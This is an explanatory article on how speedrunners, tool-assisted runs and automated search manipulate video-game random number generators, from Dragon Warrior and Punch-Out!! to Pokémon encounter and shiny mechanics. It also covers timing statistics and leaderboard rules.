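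By then Acmlm could predict nearly every random result in the game, including encounters, enemy health, damage and enemy moves. The exception was the effect of pausing on the map. During a pause, the game reads the controller repeatedly until the player presses Start again, and each reading advances the generator. This happens 86 or 87 times per frame, and Acmlm found it hard to predict which, so avoiding battles on the map still took some trial and error.

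RationalMonkey took this approach further in a later run, which TASVideos published with a time of 17 minutes and 13 seconds. RationalMonkey wrote thousands of lines of code to simulate the game and used A* search to plan each fight. A* is a standard method that explores the most promising partial plans first, judging each by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining.

RationalMonkey then tried to join these plans into one for the whole game, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible delays at each step, six steps already give a million combinations. The search got only as far as the first "deathwarp", a deliberate death that returns the hero to the castle. Uncertainty about pauses added to the computation, because the program had to follow many plans that might turn out to be impossible. Each pause also takes at least 3 frames, so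 lengthening an existing pause sometimes lost less time than adding another.

Most of the 35 seconds this run gained came from the route. RationalMonkey reports that skipping a piece of armour saved 33 seconds, even after the extra healing it required.

### What searching cannot produce

A search can only find results that the game's code allows, and trial and error may not show which those are. The forum member Emptyeye asked Acmlm whether the run could have used critical hits on the Dragonlord, and recalled landing one once, but wasn't certain. Acmlm had seen none in several hundred hits and guessed that the chance, if any, might be about 1 in 256. At those odds, 300 hits would still produce no critical hit about 31 percent of the time, so only the code could settle the question.

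Delays are also useless against a computer opponent whose program rates a single move as the best. According to TASVideos, the player can only create a different situation, where the opponent can't make that move or no longer rates it as highly. This is true even if the top-rated move is a bad one.

According to TASVideos, rare events become a problem at odds of about 1 in 1,000, when the average wait at 60 frames a second is nearly 17 seconds. Much rarer results may never occur. *Dragon Warrior*, for example, computes its random numbers from two bytes, which have only 65,536 possible combinations. At one advance per frame, the sequence must repeat within about 18 minutes, slightly longer than Acmlm's whole 2010 run. If none of those states leads to the wanted series of draws, waiting longer cannot help, and the player has to change what happens between the draws.

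### Searching automatically, and the NetHack wins

A program can also run the basic loop by itself. According to a reply in Flack's thread, Bisqwit, who made a run of the first *Mega Man*, wrote a bot that tried huge numbers of button combinations to get weapon refills.

The company Antithesis has taken this much further. It sells deterministic testing, running a customer's program in an environment that can repeat any run exactly so engineers can reproduce bugs. Its staff also test the system on old games. *My quest to see all of Tetris* (Grieser, 2026) describes the method on the Nintendo Entertainment System. The system returns to a known state, plays a short burst of random inputs, measures the effect, and saves the states that look useful for the goal. It then starts again from one of those states.

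Because the inputs determine everything that happens in the game, the search system stores all the inputs but only some snapshots. To return to a particular moment, it loads the nearest earlier snapshot and replays the inputs from there. A typical setup searches with 32 emulated consoles at once.

Choosing which states to keep is harder than restoring them. An Antithesis article on the original *Castlevania* describes a search that got stuck in the sixth stage at three crushers that move up and down. The system divided the level into 32-pixel squares and kept exploring from a saved state in each. Near the crushers, the saved state often had the hero under a descending crusher, where he would die whatever the next inputs were. Because he still had full health, the system scored the state as a good place to start.

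With smaller squares of 16 pixels, the search could save in a safe place after each crusher, so it no longer had to pass all three with a single lucky sequence. This shortens the search, just as it did for the three 1 in 16 events. The engineers also used the crushers' positions to tell states apart, which kept hopeless states separate from survivable ones.

In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) applied the company's system to *NetHack*, a famously hard game, partly because death is permanent. They report that it finds a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80 percent of seeds, with a median time of under two minutes when it succeeds. People or AI agents can describe part of a strategy and leave the search to fill in the rest, so the system does not rely only on blind button presses. Ryan and colleagues say that being able to run the game deterministically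 was the bare minimum for beating it.

Grieser explains that for Antithesis, "beating" a game normally means finding a set of inputs that leads to a win. The 80 percent is therefore the share of seeds for which the search found such inputs in time. It is a poor guide to how often a player would win in one continuous game, because a death ends only one attempt among many when a search can return to earlier states. The five minutes are clock time, and a system that plays many games in parallel can fit far more than five minutes of play into them. The post also advertises the company's product, but this doesn't make the result less plausible, since winning inputs are easy to check by replaying them.

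In an ordinary win, the player can't return to an earlier point in the game and try again. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports such a win by the AI model GPT-6 Astra, which played on a public server and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns.

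## How human players hit the right frame

A person playing on a console cannot go back to a savestate or read the generator's state from the console's memory. Players instead start from a point where the state is always the same, such as switching on the console, resetting it or loading a save file. They repeat a rehearsed series of actions to bring the generator to the same point every time, and time the last button press using a sound, a visual cue or a stopwatch.

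According to Glitch City Wiki, players often save and reset just before a manipulation, because many games leave the generator's state out of the save file. The state after a hard reset is then known, regardless of when the player pressed buttons earlier in the game. However, Raagentreg found in *Any% Glitchless Manip Route / Notes* that the starting state in a Pokémon card game varies with the contents of the player's deck, so the route includes a few cards that the runner never plays.

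### The Masamune, step by step

Because loading a save file resets the drop generator in the Saturn version of *Symphony of the Night*, a player can rehearse the way to the Black Panther's sword, the Masamune. Castlevania Speedrunning gives this route:

1. Save in the room near the boss Medusa, restart the game by pressing Start, A, B and C together, and load the file.
2. Start holding right during the loading animation. At the ledge leading out of the room, jump at a medium height, so that the hero, Alucard, does not catch on either corner.
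3. When the screen goes black between rooms, let go of everything and hold the button that turns Alucard into a bat. He transforms as soon as the next room loads.
4. Let the bat drift into position, then perform a wing smash (a fast dash) as the fifth note of the music begins. The bat flies straight through a Balloon Pod and the panther.

Only the wing smash needs exact timing. A player who prefers to watch the screen can start the input when a cluster of clouds reaches the corner of a stone wall. The wiki calls the wing smash a frame-perfect trick and says the sword can save minutes, but it gives no success rate for runners.

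### The chance of hitting a window

Suppose a player's timing errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the right frame, with a standard deviation of two frames. About two thirds of presses then land within two frames, or 33 milliseconds, of the target. The player hits a one-frame window about 20 percent of the time, because it extends only half a frame, or a quarter of a standard deviation, to either side of its centre. A three-frame window extends three quarters of a standard deviation to either side, and the player hits it about 55 percent of the time.

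| Window | Error of 1 frame | Error of 2 frames | Error of 4 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 38% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 frames | 87% | 55% | 29% |
| 4 frames | 95% | 68% | 38% |
| 8 frames | over 99% | 95% | 68% |

These figures assume that the player's presses land on the right frame on average. Someone who is two frames late on average, with the same spread, hits a one-frame window only 12 percent of the time.

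Two frames is a realistic error for a press timed with a stopwatch. Summoningsalt, a record-holding runner of the boxing game *Mike Tyson's Punch-Out!!*, told Kotaku about hitting an eight-frame window 90 to 95 percent of the time. If those presses centre on the middle of the window, their standard deviation is 2.0 to 2.4 frames.

Players can time practised presses against a visible opponent much more accurately. According to Time Extension's *After Five Years And 75,000 Attempts, Punch-Out's Mike Tyson Is Knocked Out* (2025), Summoningsalt beat the game's last boxer in under two minutes on the in-game clock, which runs about three times as fast as a real one. The fight included 21 frame-perfect punches. If each had a 20 percent chance of success, all 21 would succeed about once in 477 trillion fights. One success in 75,000 attempts suggests a chance of at least 59 percent per punch, or a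 timing error of about 0.6 frames. The 59 percent is a rough estimate from a single success, and is probably too low because the fight also required perfect dodges and a good deal of luck.

Missing matters less if the player can try again. At 20 percent per try, five tries give a 67 percent chance of at least one success, and ten give 89 percent. In a speedrun, each try takes time, so another one is worth making only if the chance of success times the time saved is more than the time the try takes. If the Masamune saves two minutes, a try with a 20 percent chance has to take less than 24 seconds. At the usual odds of 1 in 300, it would have to take less than 0.4 seconds, which isn't enough time to reach the panther.

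### Making the window wider

Players can often hold a button early instead of pressing it exactly on time, which runners call buffering. It works when the game ignores the button until a certain frame and then responds if the player is already holding it, as with the bat transformation in the Masamune route.

Raagentreg's card game allows a limited version of this. Its generator runs at full speed only on the screen for continuing a saved game. While the game displays the save file's data, it doesn't read the controller on some frames, called lag frames. Holding A through them gives a four-frame window for entering the file. For a player with a timing error of two frames, this raises the chance of success from 20 to 68 percent. Pressing too early can still fail, because a press on one particular frame before the window also enters the file. Once the player is walking around, the generator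 advances only about once a second, so a runner who needs a later number can wait a second or two.

Good frames don't have to be next to each other to help. In *Extensive introduction into 3 advanced abstract RNG-manipulation methodologies for various games*, AranJaeger gives a formula for choosing where to aim:

chance of success = p(−n) × d(−n) + … + p(0) × d(0) + … + p(n) × d(n)

Here p(k) is the chance that the player arrives k frames after the intended frame (or before it, if k is negative), and d(k) is 1 if that frame gives a good result and 0 if it doesn't. In AranJaeger's example, a player is equally likely to arrive on any of five frames. If the middle three are good, the player succeeds 60 percent of the time. If every frame except the middle one is good, the player succeeds 80 percent of the time, despite aiming at the bad frame.

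That example treats all five frames as equally likely. If the player's timing error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two frames, the advantage shrinks to 59 percent against 55. With a standard deviation of one frame, the three frames in a row are better, at 87 percent against 60.

The same reasoning applies to the Masamune, which has two winning frames, four frames apart. With an error of two frames, aiming halfway between them succeeds about 24 percent of the time, and aiming at either one succeeds about 23 percent. With an error of one frame, aiming halfway succeeds 12 percent of the time and aiming at either one succeeds 38 percent.

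### AranJaeger's three methods

AranJaeger tested a method that uses movement that comes out the same even if the player's timing is slightly off. The goal was to enter Ridley's room in *Super Metroid* on one of the four consecutive frames that give a good series of attacks. Taco, a former maker of tool-assisted runs, wrote a script that listed the attacks for every plausible arrival frame.

The route starts from power-on and relies on held directions. For example, while the heroine, Samus, is falling past a platform, the player can start holding left at any point in a fairly long window. She ends up against the platform's edge regardless, so the difference in timing disappears. This doesn't work in the earlier menus, where the player instead mashes two buttons as fast as possible to keep the variation small.

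AranJaeger then measured the usual arrival frame and shifted it towards the target. Changing the angle of Samus's arm cannon while she is on the ground moves her forward one pixel. Going back through a door and returning adds a fixed delay, as does walking through a room instead of running. The finished route gave a good series of attacks in 13 of 30 tries, or 43 percent. With so few tries, the true rate could be from about 27 to 61 percent.

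This method suits a generator that advances on its own and an event that depends on when the player arrives. The game must also offer enough forgiving movement, which AranJaeger warns may be too slow for a speedrun. The Ridley route was for finishing the game with as little damage as possible, so speed mattered less.

AranJaeger's guide also describes trapping the generator in a short cycle. *Super Metroid* uses a faulty version of the linear congruential formula, and its 65,536 possible values fall into three groups, each ending in its own loop. One loop contains only 87 values. In rooms with lava or acid, the game swaps the two halves of the current value once per frame, which can move it from one group to another.

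To use this, the player enters a heated room where an enemy sets the generator to a fixed value, and lets the heat kill Samus after a set number of frames. The game over screen stops the swapping while the value is in the small loop, and the value stays in that loop after the player loads a save. At one advance per frame, the same 87 results then repeat every 1.45 seconds. Few games have both a small loop and a way into it, so the method rarely applies.

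In the remaining method, the player watches what happens on the way to the event, uses it to work out which states are still possible, and switches to a suitable route. AranJaeger considered this largely speculative and knew of no game where anyone had used it. Glitch City Wiki describes a similar technique in Pokémon speedruns, where players watch how characters on the map move and then recover from a press that was slightly early or late.

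All three methods are mainly for generators that advance on their own. If a generator advances only when the player does something, the player can count actions instead of frames. Sioneus's *Manip for Glitchless Speedrun* describes such a route through the role-playing game *Shin Megami Tensei II*. The runner presses B on one exact frame of the save-file screen and then follows a script for about an hour of play, including which enemies to fight, which to run from and what to answer when demons talk.

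Walking, talking, fighting, casting spells and opening certain menus all use random numbers, but only in areas where enemies can appear. One extra step there ends the manipulation. The runner also has to walk the same way through safe areas, because movement affects the phase of the moon, which determines how strong the bosses are. If a boss does a different amount of damage, the generator ends up in a different state.

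### Making King Hippo open his mouth

In *Mike Tyson's Punch-Out!!*, the player can hurt the boxer King Hippo only when he opens his mouth, and he has to open it at least three times before the player can knock him out. Normally he has a 3 in 8 chance of opening it. Lucandor158 and a brother, Zoxsox, worked out how the game determines this and found a way to make King Hippo open his mouth on his first punch every time.

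The game keeps a running total of the player's button presses in one byte of memory. Each frame of holding Right adds 1, Down adds 2, A adds 16, and the other buttons have their own values. A second byte counts frames from 0 to 255. The game rearranges the bits of both bytes and adds the results, and King Hippo opens his mouth if the last three binary digits of the sum are 001, 011 or 110. For example, if the button total is 83 and the frame count is 156, the rearranged values are 39 and 106. Their sum, 145, ends in 001 in binary, so the mouth opens.

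No runner could keep track of the button total through several fights. But if the runner never presses Right or Down, every press adds a multiple of 4, and the last two bits of the total stay 0. After the rearrangement, those two bits are the first and last of the three that matter, so only the middle one is unknown. If the frame counter supplies 001, the sum must end in 001 or 011, and the mouth opens in both cases.

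Lucandor158's explanation mentions only the counter's two outer bits, but the middle bit also has to be 0. If it is 1, it could carry over and make the sum end in 101, which keeps the mouth shut. This would also explain why a runner who misses the window by up to eight frames still has a 50 percent chance. A shift of eight frames changes the counter's middle bit, so the result depends on the unknown bit in the button total.

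The game can start a fight only on every eighth frame, so eight consecutive frames lead to the same start. The right group of eight recurs every 256 frames, or about 4.3 seconds. The runner starts a stopwatch when releasing the reset button and starts the fight at 5:04, almost exactly in the middle of one of these groups. Avoiding Right and Down makes little difference, except that the runner can't duck in the earlier fight against Von Kaiser.

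The later punches are harder to control. Summoningsalt told Kotaku that the third punch opens the mouth if the frames on which the player lands the first two add up to 3 or 4, and that nothing on the screen helps the player count frames. After practice, Summoningsalt got the third opening about 75 percent of the time. In the run that Kotaku reported, the fight took almost two seconds less than usual, and the record for the whole game improved from about 15:10.5 to 15:10.11.

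Waiting for the window can cancel out this gain, because a runner who arrives at a random moment waits about 2.1 seconds on average. The greater benefit is that fewer record attempts fail at King Hippo. Three independent 3 in 8 chances all succeed only about 5 percent of the time. Summoningsalt (2016) described the luck needed for an earlier record, set before this route existed, as "absolutely insane".

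### When the press misses

Players need to find out quickly when they miss the frame. In *Shin Megami Tensei II*, meeting two poltergeists in the first encounter confirms that the runner hit the right frame, so a failed attempt wastes little time. On the Masamune route, the player can tell how far off the press was from the item or critical hit that appears instead. In Raagentreg's card game, the generator occasionally advances one time more or less than usual while loading. If the timing seems right but the duel still goes wrong, Raagentreg advises trying the neighbouring options, such as waiting two seconds instead of one.

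In some routes, a miss still leads to another good result. In *Super Mario RPG*, Bowser's Keep has six doors, and the game sets what is behind each one when the player enters. Runners want to avoid the two that lead to battles. *Bowser Door Manip*, a guide to the game, describes a very easy method in which the player saves at Mario's Pad, resets and holds a few buttons on the way out. This puts the battles behind doors 3 and 6. The generator doesn't run on the world map, so the trip to the keep needs no precise timing.

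A harder method, starting from Nimbus Land, is about 16 seconds faster. The runner has to dismiss a text box within a window of seven frames in the Japanese version or eight in the English one. Each frame in the window produces a different arrangement of doors, and a flowchart helps the runner work out which one it is, so any of those frames will do. A runner with a typical error of two frames would hit a seven-frame window 92 percent of the time. The Japanese version also has a second chart for presses that miss the window.

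Resetting between parts of a game also keeps a mistake in one part from ruining the next. At live events, some runners reset after every chapter of a strategy game so that the generator starts each chapter from the same state.

### What leaderboards allow

The *Site Rules* of speedrun.com, which hosts leaderboards for many games, forbid savestates, frame-by-frame play and programs that read the game's memory during a run. Runners can still use a script to develop a route, as AranJaeger did, but not to follow the route during a run. Turbo controllers, which press a button rapidly by themselves, need special permission. The fastest *Super Mario RPG* method requires either a turbo controller or very quick text advancement.

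The site's rules let each game's community make exceptions for conveniences such as item trackers, but these tools shouldn't show runners anything they wouldn't otherwise know. The general rules don't mention stopwatches or metronomes, and they advise runners to ask a moderator about anything unusual, so decisions about timing aids fall mostly to each game's community.

Lucandor158 thought an ordinary stopwatch should be uncontroversial, since most speedrunners already have a timer running. Lucandor158 expected some concern about timers that detect a reset automatically or count down to the press, but favoured allowing all these timers. Lucandor158 did ask runners not to use the King Hippo route in an upcoming tournament, because players were supposed to start each fight at the same time and those who could practise the new route quickly would have had an unfair advantage.

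The *Gothic* leaderboard's preliminary rules banned metronomes, and in the forum thread *Metronome banned?* a runner asked how anyone could enforce this. One of the game's glitches needs a gap of about 720 milliseconds between two key presses, which is one beat at 83 beats per minute, a tempo many songs share. Someone replied that without the ban, players who wanted to run the game without outside help would be at a disadvantage. The runner who had started the thread suggested marking runs that used a metronome instead of forbidding them. Moderators of a Pokémon card game similarly made a separate category for runs that use a timer or metronome to manipulate the game's strongest opponents.

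*Minecraft* runners have more detailed rules for calculators. Under *rules v2*, an earlier version, runners could use a four-function calculator, any printed reference sheet and a list of named programs, most of which help locate places in the game's world. All other programs were banned. Anyone proposing a new one had to publish its code, and it could use only the player's position, direction and dimension (which of the game's worlds the player is in). Runners playing on a random map could not try to learn its full seed.

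## Choosing a Pokémon encounter, step by step

Much like speedrunners, Pokémon players start from a known state and press a button a known time later. That press determines more than it would in most games, because when a wild Pokémon appears in a third-generation game, the game draws at least seven random numbers almost at once. These determine the creature's species, level, gender, temperament and strengths, and sometimes its colour. A player who knows which state leads to which numbers can choose all of these traits in advance.

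### From one state to one creature

While the player walks through tall grass, the game keeps checking whether something appears. In *Ruby* and *Sapphire*, according to TASVideos, it divides an output by 2,880 and starts an encounter if the remainder is below 320, or one time in nine. It then makes these draws:

| Draw | How the game uses the output | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remainder by 100 | Encounter slot, and so the species |
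| 2 | Remainder by the number of possible levels | Level |
| 3 | Remainder by 25 | Nature |
| 4 and 5 | Joined into one 32-bit number | Personality value |
| 6 | Three groups of five bits | Strength in HP, Attack and Defense |
| 7 | Three groups of five bits | Strength in Speed, Special Attack and Special Defense |

TASVideos lists the level draw but doesn't explain its purpose. Kaphotics, a researcher in Smogon's forum thread *RNG Manipulation in FireRed/LeafGreen*, worked out what it does by fixing the generator's state in an emulator and looking at what appeared.

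An encounter slot is an entry in an area's list of wild Pokémon, and the same species can fill several slots. Most areas have twelve slots, with chances of 20, 20, 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 4, 1 and 1 percent, according to Smogon. Fishing uses shorter lists. With the best rod, a remainder from 0 to 39 gives the most common catch, and only a remainder of 99 gives the rarest.

The nature is one of 25 temperaments, most of which raise one of the creature's stats and lower another. The game derives it from a hidden 32-bit number, the **personality value**, by dividing that number by 25 and taking the remainder. After drawing a nature, the game has to find a personality value that matches it. It draws two outputs, joins them and checks the remainder. If the remainder is wrong, it discards both and draws two more. This takes 25 pairs on average, but the generator's state determines the exact number.

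X-Act, in *The Process of PID and IV Creation of Non-Bred Pokemon*, works through an encounter with a Tentacool in *Emerald*. The generator is in state 0x560B9CE3, and its next five outputs are 0x2751, 0x7E48, 0xCAB4, 0x629C and 0x5EE9. Suppose the game has already drawn nature 23 (Careful). It puts the second output in front of the first to get 0x7E482751, or 2,118,657,873 in decimal. Dividing this number by 25 leaves a remainder of 23, which matches the nature, so the game keeps it.

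The personality value also determines the Tentacool's gender and ability. The value's last two hexadecimal digits, 0x51, are 81 in decimal, and a Tentacool is female if that number is 126 or less, so this one is female. Its last bit is 1, which gives the Tentacool the second of its two possible abilities. For the caterpillar Wurmple, the personality value determines which of two species it will evolve into.

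The remaining draws set the **individual values**, six inborn strengths from 0 to 31 that players usually call IVs. Each takes five bits, so one 16-bit output holds three of them with one bit left over. In X-Act's example, the game skips 0xCAB4 and uses 0x629C. Without its unused top bit, 0x629C is 11000 10100 11100 in binary, which gives 24 for Defense, 20 for Attack and 28 for HP. The output 0x5EE9 gives 23 for Special Defense, 23 for Special Attack and 9 for Speed.

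A later draw determines whether the Pokémon carries an item. *Ruby* and *Sapphire* make this draw as the screen finishes fading out before the battle, so a player who wants the item has to check it as well.

### The number that goes missing

The game skipped 0xCAB4 because of the way it draws the screen. About 60 times a second, a routine interrupts the processor to prepare the next picture. The routine also advances the generator once and discards the result. If this happens while the game is creating a Pokémon, the game skips a number in the middle of the sequence it uses for that Pokémon.

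Players distinguish three cases. In Method 1, the game uses four outputs in a row. In Method 2, the missing number falls between the personality value and the individual values, and in Method 4 it falls between the two draws for the individual values. With the same five outputs, the Tentacool would come out like this:

| Method | Outputs used for strengths | HP | Attack | Defense | Sp. Attack | Sp. Defense | Speed |
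|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0xCAB4, 0x629C | 20 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 2 | 0x629C, 0x5EE9 | 28 | 20 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 9 |
| 4 | 0xCAB4, 0x5EE9 | 20 | 21 | 18 | 23 | 23 | 9 |

All three are Careful females with the same ability, because the personality value is the same.

X-Act could find no rule for which method the game used and suggested it might depend on the terrain. In the Smogon thread, Bond697 traced the extra advance to the screen routine, and a failed experiment there supports the explanation. A player had tried to get a particular Magikarp by using a cheat tool to hold the generator's state at a fixed value, but the Magikarp had the wrong nature. According to Bond697, the tool rewrote the state on every screen refresh, so a creature whose draws spanned a refresh got some of the same numbers twice.

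Players can't easily control when the refresh falls, so they aim for the most likely method. Hozu's *Emerald Wild Pokémon* gives this as Method 2 for wild Pokémon in *Emerald*. For the 2026 Switch release of *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, Billo Guides' *Wild Encounter RNG (CFW)* recommends Method 1 in most cases, and Method 4 if the game has to reject 30 to 50 or more personality values first. Both recommendations fit Bond697's explanation. A long search takes more processor time, and the Switch probably doesn't reproduce the original's timing exactly, so the refresh can fall in a different place.

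### What makes a Pokémon shiny

Players call a Pokémon **shiny** when it appears in rare, unusual colours. Whether a Pokémon is shiny depends on its personality value and the player's two ID numbers, the visible Trainer ID and the hidden Secret ID, each from 0 to 65,535. The game splits the personality value into two 16-bit halves and compares them with the two IDs bit by bit. In each of the top 13 bit positions, the four numbers must have an even number of ones. Each position passes half the time, so the chance is 1 in 2^13, or 1 in 8,192.

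Programmers write the same test with the exclusive-or operation, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. In X-Act's example, the personality value is 0xB58F0B2A, and its halves combine to 0xBEA5. The player's IDs, 43,288 and 6,075, combine to 0xBEA3. Those two results combine to 6, and any result below 8 is shiny. (Glitch City Wiki puts the limit at 7, but its own figure of 8 winning results in 65,536 requires 8.)

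At one advance per frame, a shiny frame comes up on average once every 137 seconds. Shiny frames depend on the player's IDs, so no single list works for everyone. Each added requirement multiplies the wait. A shiny with one particular nature, from slots that come up 10 percent of the time, appears on average once every 2,048,000 frames, or about nine and a half hours. A creature with all six strengths at 31 appears about once every 208 days.

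Some combinations of personality value and strengths never appear. There are 2^32 personality values and 2^30 sets of strengths, or 2^62 combinations, but the generator has only 2^32 states, so at most one combination in a billion can occur within any one method. Bulbapedia notes that some shiny Pokémon can therefore have only certain strengths. Billo Guides' *FireRed & LeafGreen RNG (CFW)* explains how a player who wants a shiny with perfect strengths can start a new game with IDs that make the wanted personality value shiny.

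The same limit separates manipulation from editing a save file, which can produce impossible Pokémon. According to Bulbapedia, the official Video Game Championships have allowed manipulated Pokémon because the rules don't explicitly forbid them, although some players still call the practice cheating.

In *Diamond* and *Pearl*, the game sometimes forces a Pokémon to be shiny. A device called the Poké Radar lets the player meet the same species many times in a row, and after 40 in a row the chance of a shiny reaches 1 in 200. According to X-Act, the game makes a forced shiny by using two draws for the personality value, as usual, and then 13 more, one for each bit it has to correct. Two further draws set the individual values, for a total of 17.

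### Where the games get their seeds

The player's options depend on where the game gets its seed:

| Games | Source of the seed | What the player controls |
|---|---|---|
| *Ruby*, *Sapphire* | Cartridge clock | Time of start-up, then the wait |
| *Emerald* | Always 0 | The wait |
| *FireRed*, *LeafGreen* | Hardware timer, read on leaving the title screen | Moment of the press, then the wait |
| Fourth generation (*Diamond*, *Pearl* and relatives) | Date, time and delay before choosing "Continue" | Console clock, delay, later advances |
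| Fifth generation (*Black*, *White*) | Date, time, buttons held and other console data | Console clock, buttons, later advances |

*Emerald* is the easiest game to predict, but distant results take a long time to reach. Players can shorten later waits with the game's recorded battles. According to Glitch City Wiki, a recording can return the generator to an earlier state, so the player has to wait for that state only once.

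*FireRed* and *LeafGreen* have up to 65,536 possible seeds. As Smogon explains, a hardware counter starts when the "Press Start" screen appears, and the game copies its value when the player moves on. The counter runs from 0 to 65,535 about 256 times a second, too fast for anyone to pick a value directly. But the game responds to presses only once per frame. Each frame, the counter goes round four times and ends up 18,752 higher, so pressing one frame late gives a completely different seed, but pressing on the same frame gives nearly the same one. Small differences in the processor's work still shift the value a little. Kaphotics found that holding a button during a frame almost always adds one to the counter, which is why Smogon advises a single short press instead of mashing. One player who pressed in a fixed rhythm kept landing in three narrow groups of seeds.

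In the fourth generation, the player sets the console's clock and then times the delay before choosing "Continue". According to mingot's *RNG Abuse Guide (DPPt)*, the player also has to get the number of draws after entering the game right. The player no longer has to wait for weeks, because a search program can find a date and delay that put a good result near the start of the sequence. Smogon's *DPP / HGSS RNG Manipulation Guide Part 2* therefore begins with a search for a seed.

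Fifth-generation games also read the buttons the player is holding during start-up. They use separate generators for personality values and individual values, so a shiny Pokémon can have any strengths. Players lost most of this control in later games. According to Scientific American's *These math tricks can make rare Pokémon appear out of nowhere*, traditional manipulation is virtually impossible in *Scarlet* and *Violet*.

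### Catching a chosen Trapinch in Emerald

Hozu's guide follows the capture of a Trapinch, an ant-lion creature that lives in a desert tower, from start to finish. Pokémon guides use "frame" for the number of advances since the seed. In *Emerald*, the number of frames matches the number of advances as long as the generator advances only once per frame, but the steps below use "advance" for a position in the sequence.

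1. **Pick a target.** The player enters the wanted strengths, the two IDs and the longest acceptable wait into RNG Reporter, a search program that runs the game's formula. Hozu chooses advance 59,550, about 16.6 minutes after a reset, and warns against expecting near-perfect strengths early in the sequence.
2. **Choose the leading Pokémon.** If the first Pokémon in the team has the ability Synchronize, wild Pokémon are likelier to share its nature. More sequences of draws then lead to the same personality value. For Hozu's target, no special lead leaves one possible slot, but a Synchronize lead with the Jolly nature allows all but two.
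3. **Subtract the animation.** The move Sweet Scent attracts a wild Pokémon on demand, but the generator keeps running during its animation. If an Oddish uses it, the encounter comes 261 frames after the press, plus 7 in a cave. The player therefore has to press A on frame 59,550 − 268 = 59,282.
4. **Start the clock.** The player resets the game and starts a timer at the same instant. The usual program is EonTimer, which accepts frame numbers and converts them to time.
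5. **Get to the menu quickly.** People walking around in the game use up random numbers, and opening the menu stops them. The player selects Sweet Scent and waits.
6. **Press A when the timer runs out**, then catch whatever appears.
7. **Find out which advance it came from.** The player looks for the caught Pokémon's nature and strengths in the list of results around the target.

The last step works even though the game shows stats rather than strengths. At level 20, a stat goes up by one point for every five points of strength, so each stat only narrows the possibilities. But if the press was no more than 50 frames off, there are only 101 candidates. About four of them will have the nature the player sees, and the six stats are usually enough to pick out one of those.

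### Correcting the timer

Suppose the player catches the wrong Trapinch, and the search program shows that it came from advance 59,555. Subtracting the 268 frames of animation puts the press on frame 59,287, five frames late.

Each frame on the Game Boy Advance lasts 16.743 milliseconds:

- The timer ran for 59,282 × 16.743 ms, or about 992,541 ms (16 minutes and 32.5 seconds).
- The press came 5 × 16.743 ms, or about 84 ms, too late.
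- For the next attempt, the timer should run for 992,541 − 84 = 992,457 ms.

The player still tries to press exactly on the signal. Making the signal earlier compensates for consistent delays, such as a slow reaction or starting the timer just after the reset. In EonTimer, the player only has to enter the frame that the press hit, 59,287, and the program adjusts itself.

The correction can't remove error that varies from one attempt to the next. If the player's presses scatter by about two frames, a five-frame miss is too big to be scatter alone, and moving the signal by the full amount makes sense. After a one-frame miss, it is better to leave the timer alone or average several catches, because otherwise the player would be correcting for random error. With that scatter, a player using a perfectly adjusted timer still hits a single frame only about one time in five. At nearly 17 minutes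 per attempt, a success takes almost an hour and a half on average.

Missing an earlier target wastes much less time. In ScriptersWar's *Pokemon Emerald*, the target is the legendary Pokémon Latios at frame 4,571, only 77 seconds after the reset. If the player catches one with the Impish nature and 143 HP, the press came on frame 4,567, four frames early, so the timer has to run 67 ms longer. Latios is also easier because it stands in one place, so the player can save in front of it and there is no species to choose.

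Other ways of meeting wild Pokémon are less regular. In fishing, each cast uses two random numbers, and each bite or failed attempt uses one. The game creates the Pokémon when the player presses A at the message saying it is on the hook, and Hozu warns that the number of advances before that point is inconsistent. Smashing rocks is worse, because a Pokémon appears only about 9 percent of the time, and at the time of the guide RNG Reporter couldn't predict which rocks would succeed.

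### FireRed and LeafGreen, from cartridge to Switch

In *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the player has to time two presses, one on the title screen that sets the seed and one that triggers the encounter. A wrong catch could come from mistiming either press, so the player first has to find out which seed the game started from.

NeoSyrex, who manipulated a Zapdos for the Video Game Championships, found a way to identify the seed. The strengths of a caught Pokémon reveal the generator's state when the game created it. The formula also works in reverse, so a program can step back from that state one advance at a time. The seed is always below 65,536, and numbers that small are rare in a sequence that runs up to 4.29 billion, so the program stops at the first one it reaches, which is usually the seed.

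NeoSyrex noted that this can go wrong if the player waited a long time before the catch. One state in 65,536 is that small by chance. At 60 advances a second, the probability of meeting a false seed on the way back is about 5 percent after one minute and 24 percent after five.

Players using the cartridge at first mostly worked from whichever seed they hit most often and searched its sequence for a Pokémon worth catching. For the Switch release, which came out on 27 February 2026 according to Bulbapedia's *Pokémon FireRed and LeafGreen Versions*, players can use tools to aim for a particular seed. Pokémon Automation's *Getting Started with Automated RNG Manipulation* recommends Ten Lines, a website that lists the seed produced by a button press at each moment on the title screen. The seed also depends on the version of the game, whether the sound is mono or stereo, whether the player presses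 A or Start, and any extra presses. The press always comes more than 30 seconds after launch because the opening animation has to play first. Players with a Switch 2 have to select the original Switch in Ten Lines, or the automatic programs miss by 750 ms, about 45 frames.

After the title screen, the generator advances once per frame on the screen for continuing a saved game, twice per frame in the game world, and 313 times per frame while the player is using the Teachy TV, an item that shows tutorials. In an example from Billo Guides, the target is advance 262,919, which would take about 36 minutes to reach in the game world but takes about 14 seconds with the Teachy TV. Players use the Teachy TV to get close to the target, then finish at the slower rates.

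When the count goes up by two at double speed, a player on an even number skips every odd one. Opening and closing the party menu often switches the count from even to odd. Players of the original cartridge had noticed the same problem in some indoor areas, which they called "noisy", and could often fix it by saving and reloading there.

Pokémon Automation's programs press the buttons through a microcontroller, recognise the Pokémon that appears, and correct their own timing. In the guide's example, the player first needs to know the Secret ID. Another program starts a new game with exactly timed presses, which gives a Trainer ID of 48,221 and a list of likely Secret IDs, with 18,705 at the top. To test this Secret ID, the player aims for a first Pokémon that should be shiny if the guess is right. One attempt hit the correct advance but the neighbouring seed. The next hit both, and the Pokémon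 was shiny. That is strong evidence for the guess, because a Pokémon would be shiny only about once in 8,192 times with a wrong Secret ID. If it had not been shiny, the next candidate would have been 46,295, from a press two advances earlier.

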